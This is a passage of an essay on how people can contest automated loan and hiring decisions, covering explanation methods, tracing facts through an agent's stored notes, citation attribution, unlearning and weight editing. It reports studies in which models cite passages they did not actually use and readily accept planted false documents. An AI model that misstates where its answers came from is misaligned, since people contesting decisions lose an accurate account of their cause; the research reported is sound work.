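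If the applicant is right that a larger loan should never improve her chances, and the weighted sum fits the model closely enough, then some of the model's estimates near her are wrong. The decisions near her may still all be right. At 0.60 in the invented example, the model's estimates fall when they should rise, and LIME would detect this. But the lender correctly approves everyone between 0.51 and 0.69, because the wrong estimates are still above 0.5.

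The third method, Anchors, looks for a few conditions that almost always lead the model to the same decision in nearby cases. In the German data, one simple model refused all 83 training applicants who had certain checking-account codes and loans longer than 31.5 months. Suppose that people with enough savings should be approved for long loans. Ten of the 83 applicants also met the conditions of this human rule, so it conflicts with the model's rule. If the human rule is correct, the model makes wrong decisions where both rules apply, but a refused applicant still has to show that her own refusal is one of them.

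All of this assumes that the applicant's intuition is correct, but such intuitions are often wrong. For instance, a very high income might come from irregular self-employment, and a lender can have good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently.

Freiesleben and colleagues seem right that a nearby error is not enough to overturn a decision, since most models make errors somewhere. But I think it can be a reason for someone to look at the case again, especially when the neighbouring loan differs by only 38.

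These methods also can't show which facts are false, because they describe only how the model uses the values on file, whether or not those values are true. If LIME gives a large weight to late payments, the applicant knows which entries to check first, but she still has to find the false one herself.

### When equally good models disagree

A lender could usually have trained many different models. Developers choose the type of model and its settings, and training also involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers the computer starts with. Different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but disagree about individual applicants.

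Freiesleben and colleagues use this disagreement to estimate how likely a wrong decision is. Suppose a lender trains 100 equally good models, and 30 would approve an applicant while 70 would refuse her. If the correct decision is to approve, 70 of the models are wrong about her. If it is to refuse, 30 are wrong. Nobody needs to know which is correct to see that at least 30 are wrong, so the estimated chance that a model from this group decides her case wrongly is at least 30 percent. In general:

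chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse

The bound is highest, at 50 percent, when the models split evenly. If all 100 models agree, the bound is zero, but the decision may still be wrong because the models might share a mistake.

The 30 percent is the chance that a model drawn at random from the group gets her case wrong, before anyone knows which model the lender will use. Once the lender's model has refused her, the lender can reply that 70 of its 100 models agree, and that the majority is more likely to be right. The theorem does not refute this reply. But the split does show that the outcome depended heavily on arbitrary choices, which is a good reason for a human to review the case.

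The bound also assumes that every value on file is true. The theorem about wrong facts instead assumes that the model is right and the file may be wrong. A person with a false entry could use both by asking the lender to run all 100 models on the corrected values. If approvals rise from 30 to 95, the correction matters under almost any reasonable model, and the lender can hardly attribute the new result to a quirk of the model it chose. If they rise only from 30 to 45, her case is weaker, even if the lender's own model now approves her.

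Lenders would object to the cost of training many models and checking that each is accurate and fair. Freiesleben and colleagues also want the models drawn at random and without regard to the applicant's data. Otherwise a lender could choose models that supported its decision.

### What-if access

The what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues propose would take much less work. They define it as letting the person choose the altered inputs and get back the model's estimated probability. This is more useful than a yes or no because she can also see how close she came to the threshold.

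Rodríguez would have needed only one query on his own form, with the answer to question 19 changed from yes to no, to see how much the error changed his score. This would not have required publishing the formula. The other prisoner's reassessment happened to give him roughly the same comparison, but it was based on that prisoner's form. Even a query on his own form would not have shown how the parole board would have responded.

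The number of queries a person needs depends on what she already knows. If she can prove several errors, she needs only one query that corrects them all together. Testing them separately can mislead her, as it would mislead the applicant to the invented lender who had two false late payments.

Someone with five doubtful entries has a harder time telling which are worth proving, because there are 31 possible combinations of corrections. But if each correction can only help her, six queries are enough. She first corrects all five. If the model still refuses her, proving them will not change this decision. If it approves her, she restores the original entries one at a time, correcting an entry again only if restoring it loses her the approval. The remaining corrections are enough to win approval, so she can concentrate on proving those.

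A loan applicant can't reliably find an error she doesn't suspect, however many what-if queries she runs. She could discover that a lower debt figure would get her the loan, but not that the figure on file is wrong. What-if access therefore works best when she can also see the record, which shows her what to test.

Huang and Grote propose a similar system in which people can submit several counterfactuals of their own. The decision maker no longer chooses the explanation, and people can use what they know about themselves. Huang and Grote accept that queries must be limited, because the answers can reveal sensitive information or help someone copy the model. The person then has to choose which few counterfactuals to submit, perhaps by testing the most likely explanations first or by trying different kinds of facts.

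Many people would not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to patients with unexplained headaches, who know more about their own lives than the doctor but cannot tell which parts matter. They suggest help from case workers who understand the model, the relevant law and earlier disputes. A case worker could have told Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder, to test whether a better personality test result would have got him an interview.

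They acknowledge that this would be expensive. Companies would also worry about their secrets, and people who understand a model might learn to manipulate it. They add that better-off people are usually best placed to do so, which could worsen inequality. Some critics also ask why automated decisions should have to be more transparent than human ones.

Manipulation is much less of a worry when the applicant's complaint is that a fact is wrong. She may learn that a debt of zero would get her the loan, but this doesn't help her in a dispute unless she can prove that she has no debt. A lender could reduce the risk further by answering queries only about entries that the applicant has formally disputed. That would be enough for Aisha, but not for Behm, who was not disputing a fact.

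Case workers also seem less necessary for people like Aisha, who can check a ratio against her own bank statements. They would help someone who cannot read the record or does not know which documents to collect. Rodríguez, however, needed someone with the authority to order a new assessment, not expert advice. He had already found the error, worked out its effect and obtained a written promise to fix it.

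## Can a fact taken from documents or stored notes be traced and corrected?

A company can trace a fact taken from a document or stored note if it logged every step between that source and the decision. Correcting the fact is harder, because an AI agent may have drawn further conclusions from it and saved them as notes that don't mention the source. A model's citations are only partial evidence of where a fact came from, because models sometimes cite documents they did not use.

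### From a court record to a rejection

Suppose a company's hiring agent makes the same mistake as the lender's agent described earlier. Ana Silva applies for a job in accounts, and the agent opens a court record of a different Ana Silva's fraud conviction. It writes "has a fraud conviction" in its notes. Three weeks later it reads the note, but not the record, and rejects the applicant.

Between the record and the note, software normally cuts documents into short passages, stores them, and later fetches only the passages that best match a search. If the defendant's date of birth is in one passage and the verdict is in the next, the agent can read about the conviction without seeing the birth date that would have cleared Silva.

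| Link | What the company must log | What it cannot find out otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Address, version, time of access, details matched to the applicant | Whether the agent compared anything besides the name |
| Stored passage | Document and exact characters the passage came from | What the cut left out |
| Retrieved text | Search query and every passage placed in the context | What the model could read when it wrote the note |
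| Note | Wording, time, and the passages and notes it rests on | That the note came from a court record |
| Decision | Notes and documents in the context, instructions, model version, output | Which decisions a false note reached |

In *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?*, Wang, Ju and colleagues (2026) give each piece of text an exact address made up of the step in the agent's run, the field within that step and the character range. They wrote 2,000 questions about 1,207 logged sessions of synthetic agents and tested whether software could find all the evidence for an answer within 2,048 tokens. Storing the log by field instead of in fixed 512-token blocks raised the share of questions with complete evidence by 19 percentage points. Part of that gain came from leaving out chat messages, which never contained the answers. Following recorded links between steps added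 4.6 points overall and about 12 points on questions that needed several separate facts.

Their software links an output to a later step only if that step repeats an exact value from the output, such as a web address or a file name. "Has a fraud conviction" contains no such value, so this method would probably miss the link from the court record to Silva's note. The agent has to record that link itself when it writes the note.

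Even a complete log does not show which step was at fault. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) labels one step in each of more than 1,300 agent runs as the root cause of an action and, in some runs, marks other steps that only passed its effect along. Under this scheme, the court record would be the root cause of Silva's rejection, and the note would be a step that passed its effect along. People and software reading a log can easily confuse the two. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best language models find the responsible step only about 14 percent of the time on one benchmark, which is a good reason to rerun an episode as well as read its log.

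Without a log, an applicant may not learn that there is a fact to dispute. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a user cannot correct an outdated preference if the agent presents its behaviour as a general tendency of the model. Similarly, if the company tells Silva only that she seemed a poor fit for a job involving money, she has no reason to suspect that a court record was used.

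### Why a citation does not prove use

Suppose the agent cites a document for each of its reasons. The document may merely agree with the reason, even though Silva would naturally assume that it led the agent to that reason.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused a model to make it. The court record caused the note about Silva but does not support it, because the record concerns someone else. A model can also write a statement from its trained weights and then cite a passage that supports the statement but did not cause it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, therefore recommend recording support and influence as separate relations.

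A person contesting a decision mainly needs to know what caused it. If Silva disproves a document that the agent cited but did not use, the company can accept her evidence and the decision will stay the same. She still needs to know whether each statement's source supports it, because an unsupported statement is a promising one to dispute.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how firmly citations are tied to sources. They gave a model five passages and a question, and it answered with a citation after each sentence. They then copied four words of the answer into an uncited passage and asked again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but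 cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

For the standard version of the model, Qwen2.5-7B, the citation moved to the altered passage in 14.0 and 14.8 percent of cases on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1 percent on a third, and 2.9 percent on questions about other web pages. The added words sometimes contain the answer, as they do here, so some of these citations are more reasonable than they look. But the citation is still weak evidence of where an answer came from if four copied words can move it.

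Khan and Bhuyan also tested three agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations were no more reliable, although the experiment could have missed a difference of less than about seven points. This is unsurprising, because the model gets the same reward for a correct answer whichever passage it cites.

### Removing and altering passages

A more direct way to find the cause of a statement is to take away part of the context and see whether the model still makes it. The obvious version removes one passage at a time, which takes a run of the model for every passage. ContextCite needs fewer runs. It splits the context into sentences, deletes a random selection of them, and measures how likely the model now is to produce the original statement. After repeating this many times, it fits a weighted sum, much as LIME does with a loan applicant's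 data:

log-odds of the statement ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 otherwise, and b is a constant. A large weight wᵢ means the statement depended heavily on sentence i. The method pushes most weights towards zero, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, and two sentences were mainly responsible for the statement.

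*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) extends the idea to agents. It reveals an agent's log one step at a time and measures how much each step raises the likelihood of the final action. It then alters individual sentences in the most influential steps. In Silva's case, the likelihood of rejection would presumably jump when the note appeared. The company would then have to repeat the analysis, with the note in place of the rejection, to find out what led the agent to write the note.

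Deleting a passage can give misleading results when the same information is available elsewhere. If the context contains both the court record and a news report about the trial, deleting either one leaves the other. ContextCite reduces this problem by deleting many sentences at once, so some of its runs will include neither. But it can't delete what the model learned in training.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared how four attribution methods, including ContextCite, ranked the same passages before and after the model received further training on the relevant knowledge. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means that they match. A low attribution score can therefore mean that a passage was irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content.

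Trinh and colleagues treat this instability as a failure, which is right if the score is supposed to identify supporting evidence. If it is supposed to measure causes, the instability is not a failure, because a passage does matter less once the model can answer without it. The score has a more basic limitation for someone contesting a fact. It measures the effect of removing a record, while Silva wants to know what the agent would have done with the correct one.

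Replacing a fact comes closer to answering that question. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, and changed it everywhere in the passages. If the model then gave the new number, it had relied on the passages, and if it repeated the old one, it had answered from its weights. They discarded answers that gave neither number.

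Between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of answers came from the model's weights, depending on the model. In one model family, the rate rose from 1.2 percent for the smallest model to 13.3 percent for the largest. These models are small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the trend continues in larger ones.

Two of the models also kept the old date more often when the change was larger. They kept it in 4.6 and 8.5 percent of cases when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and in 16.3 and 17.6 percent when the shift was 120 to 200 years. That is mildly encouraging, since most real corrections are plausible.

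The four larger models attached citations to 89 to 100 percent of the answers they gave from their weights, about as often as to other answers. The cited passages could not support those answers because they no longer contained the old number. Yet a standard program that judges whether a passage supports a statement did no better than chance at identifying these answers. ContextCite also did no better than chance on the one model it was tested on.

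The most successful methods compared the model's probabilities for the disputed number with and without the passages. Given one answer from the model's weights and one from the passages, they correctly identified which was which about 79 percent of the time. But when Abbas and colleagues used such a method to flag suspicious citations, fewer than half of the flags were right. The method mostly detected whether the model had learned a fact, and a model that has learned a fact may still take it from the passage.

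This is a serious problem for a company that wants to check millions of answers automatically, but it matters much less for Silva, who disputes one known fact. The company can change that fact and run the model again, as Abbas and colleagues did, without guessing where the original answer came from.

### When a corrected document contradicts training

Most applicants are private people, and a model has learned nothing about them. The risk is greater if the applicant shares a name with someone notorious. If newspapers covered the other Ana Silva's trial, the model may still associate the name with fraud after the company removes the court record.

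*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) measured how often five models accept a document that contradicts their training. It used 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each document was a single sentence stating a wrong answer. The model sometimes saw the document straight away and sometimes only after answering the question itself. A further test, on 100 of the questions, instructed the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

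| Model | Accepted the document when shown it alone | After first giving its own answer | When told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

When the instructions told the models to use only the document, all five accepted it every time. Companies can therefore do a lot to make corrections effective by choosing the right instructions. But all these documents were false, so a model that accepts true corrections this readily will also accept planted ones.

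The middle column is probably the most relevant to agents, because an agent's saved note resembles an answer it has already given. Claude was less likely to accept the document when the fact was well known, doing so in 72 percent of cases for the best-known questions and 95 percent for the most obscure third. The experiment did not test saved notes, but it suggests that adding a correction while leaving "has a fraud conviction" in place is risky, especially if the namesake is famous.

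In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026), a model often repeated an outdated fact even though the correction was in the same context. *BlindToChange* (2026) describes two benchmarks in which systems correctly identified the current state but still acted on the old one. A company should therefore check the agent's decision after a correction, since the agent may state the right fact when asked and still fail to use it.

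### Notes that go beyond their sources

The hiring agent's note went wrong because the record was about someone else. Agents also write notes that misrepresent documents about the right person.

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, audited 400 notes that two systems had written from two sets of long conversations. Each note cited the passages it came from, but those passages failed to fully support 42.5 percent of the notes from one set and 51 percent from the other. Liu and Zhao then searched everything said before each note was written and added as many as 12 more passages. This was enough to support about 60 percent of the notes whose citations had fallen short. Between 17 and 21 percent of all notes remained unsupported.

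Language models made the judgements about support, though human reviewers agreed with 96 percent of a sample. The search was also limited, so Liu and Zhao set aside a few notes whose evidence they might have missed.

Missing citations make a note harder to correct as well as to check. Suppose the agent had based Silva's note on the court record and a news report but cited only the news report. If the company later rejected the court record and searched for notes that cited it, the search would not find Silva's.

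Some unsupported notes combined true facts into a false statement. In one conversation, Sharon Brown hoped to found a sports academy and, separately, had supportive friends and contacts. The note presented her as already building the academy with their support. A hiring agent could make a similar mistake with an applicant who was charged with fraud but acquitted.

Liu and Zhao also tested whether language models could block unsupported notes before the agent saved them. The models let through 59 to 90 percent of these notes, depending on the model and the method. Stricter checking can cause valid notes to be rejected. When the researchers asked one model to confirm four additional true details about each valid note, the share it accepted fell from 93 to under 3 percent.

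Notes can become less accurate as agents periodically rewrite and merge them. When the model Gemma first wrote its notes, 16 percent of them changed an event's status, for example by describing a plan as something that had happened. After four rounds of rewriting, 78 percent did. Conditions differed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain all of the increase. A few rounds could turn "may be the Ana Silva convicted of fraud" into "has a fraud conviction", and the company would need every earlier version of the note to discover the change.

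### Recording what each note rests on

Suppose the company accepts that the court record is about someone else and deletes it. The note "has a fraud conviction" remains, along with anything the agent inferred from the note, such as "unsuitable for roles with access to money". A search for the deleted record would not find that inference, because it mentions neither the court nor fraud.

The computer scientist Jon Doyle addressed this problem in 1979 with a truth maintenance system, a program that stores the reasons for each belief. When someone withdraws a premise, the program also withdraws every belief that depended on it, unless another valid reason supports that belief. In Silva's case, it would drop both notes but keep "lacks an accounting qualification", which did not depend on the court record.

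Doyle's method requires someone to state the reasons, but an agent reading emails and web pages receives them as ordinary text. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, built a memory called Tether that extracts these reasons automatically. They tested it on simulated agents that publish items such as software libraries only if they pass verification. For example, a library might pass because a component it uses passed, and the component might pass because the cryptographic key that signed it was valid. Many conversations later, the user mentions that the key is no longer valid. The agent's saved note that the library passed was true when written but is now false, and it does not mention the key.

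The rule for each verdict is simple:

verdict stands = its own check stands AND everything it rests on stands

When the agent records a verdict, Tether also records what the verdict depends on, because that information is usually in the same conversation. Whenever the agent later reads its notes, Tether follows these dependencies and marks a verdict as unsettled if anything it depends on has failed. The agent then has to verify the item again.

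The researchers compared Tether with a memory of plain facts, three published memory systems, and an agent that verified everything afresh:

| Memory | Share of items published despite a failure in something they rest on | Verification calls per request |
|---|---|---|
| None, verify everything | 0% | 4.05 |
| Plain facts | 62% | 1.08 |
| Mem0 | 42% | 2.01 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 3.45 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 3.35 |
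| Tether | 0.3% | 2.54 |

Tether was almost as safe as verifying everything and needed 37 percent fewer verification calls. Marking every old verdict as unsettled after any failure was just as safe, but took 32 percent more calls than Tether. The links added little overhead, making up 11 percent of the stored memory and increasing the number of tokens the note-writing model processed by 21 percent.

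Tether's main weakness is that it can only follow links it has recorded. In the main test, users stated each dependency in the same conversation as the verification, and Tether recorded almost all of them. When users stated the dependency in an earlier conversation, the agent published 9.4 percent of the items it should have held back. When they stated it later, this rose to 22.1 percent. Weaker models also recorded fewer links, and with one of them the agent published 30 percent of these items even in the main test. In these conditions, an agent that verifies nearly everything is safer.

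The test histories are also artificial, and their dependencies are explicit. Silva's case is harder because the agent assumed the two Ana Silvas were the same person, and nobody told it that the note depended on that assumption. Wang and colleagues did not test dependencies that the agent would have to infer.

Hiring also has no equivalent of the verification service, which always gave the right answer. If Tether marked the note about Silva as unsettled, the agent might search for her name again and find the same court record. A memory like the one described in *Remembering Through Change* (Tang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) could help, because it lets an agent go back from a stored conclusion to the texts and images behind it. An agent that reopened the full court record might notice the wrong date of birth.

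Contesting an input is in one respect easier than the problem Tether tries to solve, because in a successful dispute the applicant has already identified the failed record, which nobody does in an ordinary conversation. Two other systems, MemTX and MemoRepair, can repair notes after a source fails, but Wang and colleagues point out that someone has to tell them which record failed.

### What a correction has to do

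The court record that harmed Silva is accurate, so the court has nothing to correct. The error is the company's match between that record and her. If the company only deletes its copy, the agent may find the record again next month and write the same note. Credit files have a similar problem when a deleted debt returns and the bureau has kept no record to compare it with. The company should therefore keep an entry stating that the court record concerns a different Ana Silva, and make sure the agent reads it whenever it searches for her.

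If the source document is wrong, the company has to correct every stored copy and rebuild the search index, because the old index may keep returning the old passage. Copies are easy to miss. In an early version of their experiment, Abbas and colleagues changed numbers in the text of passages but forgot to change the titles. Models could still read the old numbers there, which roughly doubled the share of answers that seemed to come from the models' weights.

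The company must then withdraw or recheck every note that depended on the false fact, whether directly or through other notes. Other agents may hold copies or summaries of these notes, so the links must include those too.

If the agent still acts on the old fact, the company needs to know which part of the memory failed. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) narrows this down by replacing parts of the memory with ideal versions. The tester first gives the agent the best available notes, regardless of what the agent searched for. If that fixes the answer, the search was probably at fault. Otherwise, the tester gives the agent the correct information directly. If the agent then answers correctly, it probably failed to write the information down properly. If it still answers incorrectly, it is probably failing to use what it reads.

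Finally, the company should list the decisions the false fact may have affected, by following the links forward from the source. For Silva there may be only one. But suppose a stored document wrongly says that a university has lost its accreditation, and the agent read it, or a note derived from it, while assessing 60 applicants. Perhaps only one has complained, and the other 59 may not know the document exists. The list will include people the company would have rejected anyway, so the company has to rerun all the listed decisions to find out who was rejected because of the error.

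Nobody seems to have measured how often a correction carries through from the source to the outcome. Wang, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing agents, including 26 benchmarks and datasets, and found no benchmark that covers this complete chain. Tracing also creates a privacy problem, because to prove how the error happened, the company has to keep evidence of a stranger's conviction in the file of an applicant who has none. It could reduce this problem by storing the record's address and a digital fingerprint of its contents instead of the text, but it would then depend on the court to keep the same version available.

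Where links are missing, the company can still use the logs of retrieved text to make a cautious list of decisions that may have been affected. If the agent ever opened the false document for an applicant, the list would include every decision about that applicant, even if no surviving note mentions the document. Some of those decisions will have had nothing to do with the document, but the company would miss fewer of the people harmed.

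## Can a fact held in a model's parameters be found and corrected?

A fact held in a model's parameters can be found and corrected only to a limited extent. Nobody can look it up in the weights, but a person can test whether the model tends to produce a particular statement about her. A developer can often make the model produce a different statement, but can't yet guarantee that the old fact has stopped affecting other answers. It is usually safer to keep facts held in the parameters out of decisions about people than to try to correct them.

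### Why there is no entry to look up

If the hiring agent's training text included news reports about the other Ana Silva's fraud trial, deleting the court record and every note based on it does not remove the association between the name and fraud from the model's weights.

During training, a computer adjusts the model's weights after each batch of text so that the model predicts that text better. A report on the trial changes a huge number of weights by tiny amounts, and later text on other subjects changes the same weights again. No single weight stands for "fraud" or records where the association came from.

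*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) contrasts large language models with search engines, which keep an index of documents and can remove a page from the results for someone's name. Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to delist web addresses, but a person who objects to something in a model's weights has no address to submit.

The memory settings in chat assistants don't let people find or correct a fact held in the model's parameters. Staufer and Morehouse (2026) point out in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* that these settings control what the assistant has saved from conversations, not what the underlying model learned in training.

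### Testing what a model associates with a name

Staufer's WikiMem dataset tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a true statement about someone than to false alternatives. It covers 243 properties that the public database Wikidata uses to describe people, including occupation, spouse and criminal convictions. It has more than 5,000 sentence templates for stating these facts, and 100 alternative values for each property.

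A model gives each token in a sentence a probability based on the tokens before it. From these, Staufer calculates how unexpected the whole sentence is to the model:

surprise = −Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

Some values are likely for anyone, and some names suggest a nationality. Staufer therefore compares the real name with a generic "this person" and with scrambled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for Jane Doe. At the setting used in the study, the generic terms cancel out, which leaves:

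score of a value = average surprise with the scrambled names − surprise with the real name

Suppose "Ana Silva's occupation is accountant" has a surprise of 9, and the same sentence with scrambled names averages 12. Accountant then scores 3, the difference between the two. If every alternative occupation scores lower, the true value ranks first and the model passes the test for that wording.

Staufer tested openly available models with between 410 million and 70 billion parameters on the occupation, language, birthplace, gender and citizenship of 100 people with a large web presence and 100 with a small one. On a strict measure that required consistent results across 11 wordings, Llama 3.1 8B had memorised 38.8 percent of the facts about the well-known people and 22.4 percent of those about the others. When one successful wording was enough, the figure for the well-known people rose above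 80 percent.

The lenient measure is probably more relevant to someone contesting a decision, since a hiring agent needs to recall a false fact only once to do harm. But WikiMem tests for true facts, so Silva would have to add the false one to the list of candidate facts. Even the lesser-known people in Staufer's study had Wikidata entries, which most applicants don't.

Staufer and Morehouse extended the method to commercial models that return only text, or text with some probabilities. Their tool gives the model a sentence whose last word is cut short, such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho", and asks it to complete the word. In two studies, 303 EU residents used the tool to check what GPT-4o produced about them.

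| Attribute | People who tested it | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% |
| Languages spoken | 30 | 63% |
| Residence | 24 | 29% |
| Academic degree | 23 | 17% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |
| Height | 47 | 0% |

GPT-4o did best on attributes that have few possible values or that can be guessed from a person's name. It was nearly always wrong about occupation, which matters much more to a lender or employer than eye colour.

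Even the high figures may overstate what the model's parameters held. Participants entered the true answers, and the model was given the first two characters of each among 20 random character pairs. For eye colour, "bl" is a large hint. The tool's comparison with an unnamed person should remove some, but perhaps not all, of this advantage.

A correct answer also doesn't show how the model arrived at it. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model may have memorised a record, combined scattered clues, inferred the attribute from context or relied on what is common in the population. A correct full date of birth is strong evidence of memorisation, because a random guess would be right less than once in 35,000 tries, while a correct gender or native language is weak evidence. Models also gave confident answers about people who don't exist,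 such as saying they were ambidextrous.

The results apply only to the model tested. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), even the leading models differ in whom they recognise. 

As of April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised some researchers and computer systems that GPT-5.5 gave hesitant answers about, and GPT-5.5 recognised more than Claude Opus 4.7 did. Silva would therefore need to test the same model version the company used.

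### Tracing a statement to training text

If a model does link Silva's name with fraud, she may want to know which training text caused the link. Researchers have two main ways to look for that text.

One way to look for the source of a fact is to search the training text for the model's own words. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes the training text of its OLMo models, released a tool for this called OLMoTrace in 2025. It finds long passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in the training text, and shows the matching documents within seconds. The tool's developers warn that a match proves only that the words were in the training text, not that they caused the answer. The search also misses documents that state the same fact in other words.

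The other way is to estimate how the answer would change if a training document had counted for slightly more or less:

influence of document z on statement s ≈ gₛᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

Here g_z is the direction to move the weights to make document z more likely, and gₛ is the corresponding direction for the statement. H describes how sharply the training error rises as the weights move away from their final values. The influence is large and positive if learning the document also makes the statement much more likely.

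This method estimates causal influence only approximately, because H is too large to compute exactly for a language model. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues later tested a version on an 8-billion-parameter model and found that an ordinary keyword search was still better at finding passages that state a fact. The documents that most influence an answer often do not contain it.

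Silva could not use either method on a typical commercial model, because she does not have its training text or weights. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) developed a test that needs only a model's answers. It estimates whether a text was in the training data by concentrating on the few tokens that reveal most, and needs about a third as many queries as testing positions uniformly. They also explored its use on closed commercial models. Even a reliable positive result would show only that the model had trained on an article about the trial, not that the article affected her application.

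Some false statements have no source document to find, because a model can combine a real person's name and home town with a crime that nobody committed.

### Filters, unlearning and retraining

The simplest correction is to put the right fact in the model's context, but this doesn't change the weights, so the model may still answer from what it learned in training.

An output filter blocks or rewrites answers that contain the false statement. This works reasonably well for a chatbot that tells strangers about Silva, but poorly for a hiring decision, because the agent could give her a low rating without mentioning fraud.

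The most thorough repair is to retrain the model from scratch without the documents that support the false association. This is extremely expensive, and the developer has to find every such document. If the documents are true reports about another Ana Silva, deleting them removes accurate information about her.

Unlearning tries to get a similar result by adjusting the existing weights. The developer chooses a set of examples to forget and a set to keep, then trains the model to do worse on the former without doing worse on the latter. A simple version minimises:

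error on the examples to keep − λ × error on the examples to forget

The number λ sets how strongly the developer favours forgetting. Staufer notes that such methods do not guarantee that the information is removed, and that people can often recover it with further training or carefully designed prompts.

*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) examined what remains after models that handle both images and text unlearn a person. At least one kind of question still recovered the person's ID number in 31 percent of cases, address in 32 percent, date of birth in 41 percent, nationality in 83 percent and gender in 100 percent. Many people share a nationality, so the model keeps learning that value from others' profiles, and a correct answer may be a guess rather than a memory. Unlearning the answer to a question about a named person also didn't erase the link from the attribute back to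 the person.

More targeted methods do better on the tests in the papers that introduce them. In *Toward Fine-Grained Forgetting* (2026), models unlearned one attribute of a person while keeping the rest of the profile. Average accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions about the removed attribute fell to between 1.3 and 3.3 percent. But *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), which introduces another method, warns that the method may not certify that the data is gone and tells users to verify this separately.

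Silva has no conviction, so removing the false one from the model is enough. If the model gets an applicant's degree wrong, it needs to learn the right one, or at least stop naming one.

### Editing the weights directly

Knowledge editing replaces one fact with another by changing a small part of the model. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues published in 2022. For example, a developer might use ROME to try to change a model's completion of "Ana Silva studied" from "law" to "accounting".

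ROME treats one weight matrix in a middle layer, W, as a kind of lookup table. When the model reads a name, earlier layers produce a list of numbers called a key, k. Multiplying it by W gives another list, the value, which later layers use to predict what follows. The edit has four steps:

1. Choose a layer. Meng and colleagues added noise to the name so that the model lost the right answer, then restored its internal activity piece by piece to see what brought the answer back. Middle layers mattered most, at the last token of the name.
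2. Compute the key k* for "Ana Silva" by averaging the activity at that token over several short texts that contain the name.
3. Search for a value v* that makes the model say "accounting", with a penalty for changing its general idea of who Silva is.
4. Change W so that k* now produces v*, while disturbing the values for other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

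W′ is the edited matrix, and v* − Wk* is the difference between the value the developer wants and the current value. The matrix C summarises which keys commonly occur and is estimated from a large sample of text. The superscript ᵀ turns a column into a row. Multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name.

Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*, so the edit works for that key. For any other key k, the value changes by:

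(v* − Wk*) × r, where r = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

If r is 0, the correction doesn't change the other fact. If r is 0.2, it moves the other fact's value by a fifth of the full correction. One such shift may do no harm, but the shifts from thousands of edits can add up.

Because the key in the formula represents the name "Ana Silva", the edit may change what the model produces about everyone with that name. If the developer removes a fraud conviction wrongly attributed to one Ana Silva, the model could start denying the real conviction of another.

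Successfully editing a fact in one layer doesn't prove that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that where tracing located a fact was a poor guide to which layers were best to edit.

### What an edit misses

An edited model can give the new answer to one question and the old answer to a closely related one. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) used MEMIT, a successor to ROME that makes many edits at once, to change the surname a model gave for the US president. The model then gave the new name for the edited sentence, and its answer to an unrelated prompt stayed the same, but it still gave the old answer to a related prompt.

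RippleEdits, a 2023 benchmark of about 5,000 edits, found that the leading methods for editing a model's weights did not consistently update related facts. For instance, if an edit changes someone's employer, the model should also change the city where she works. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the weight edits tested.

Repeated editing caused more serious damage. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues found that as they made more edits with ROME and MEMIT, models gradually lost earlier edits and other knowledge, then abruptly became unable to do ordinary tasks.

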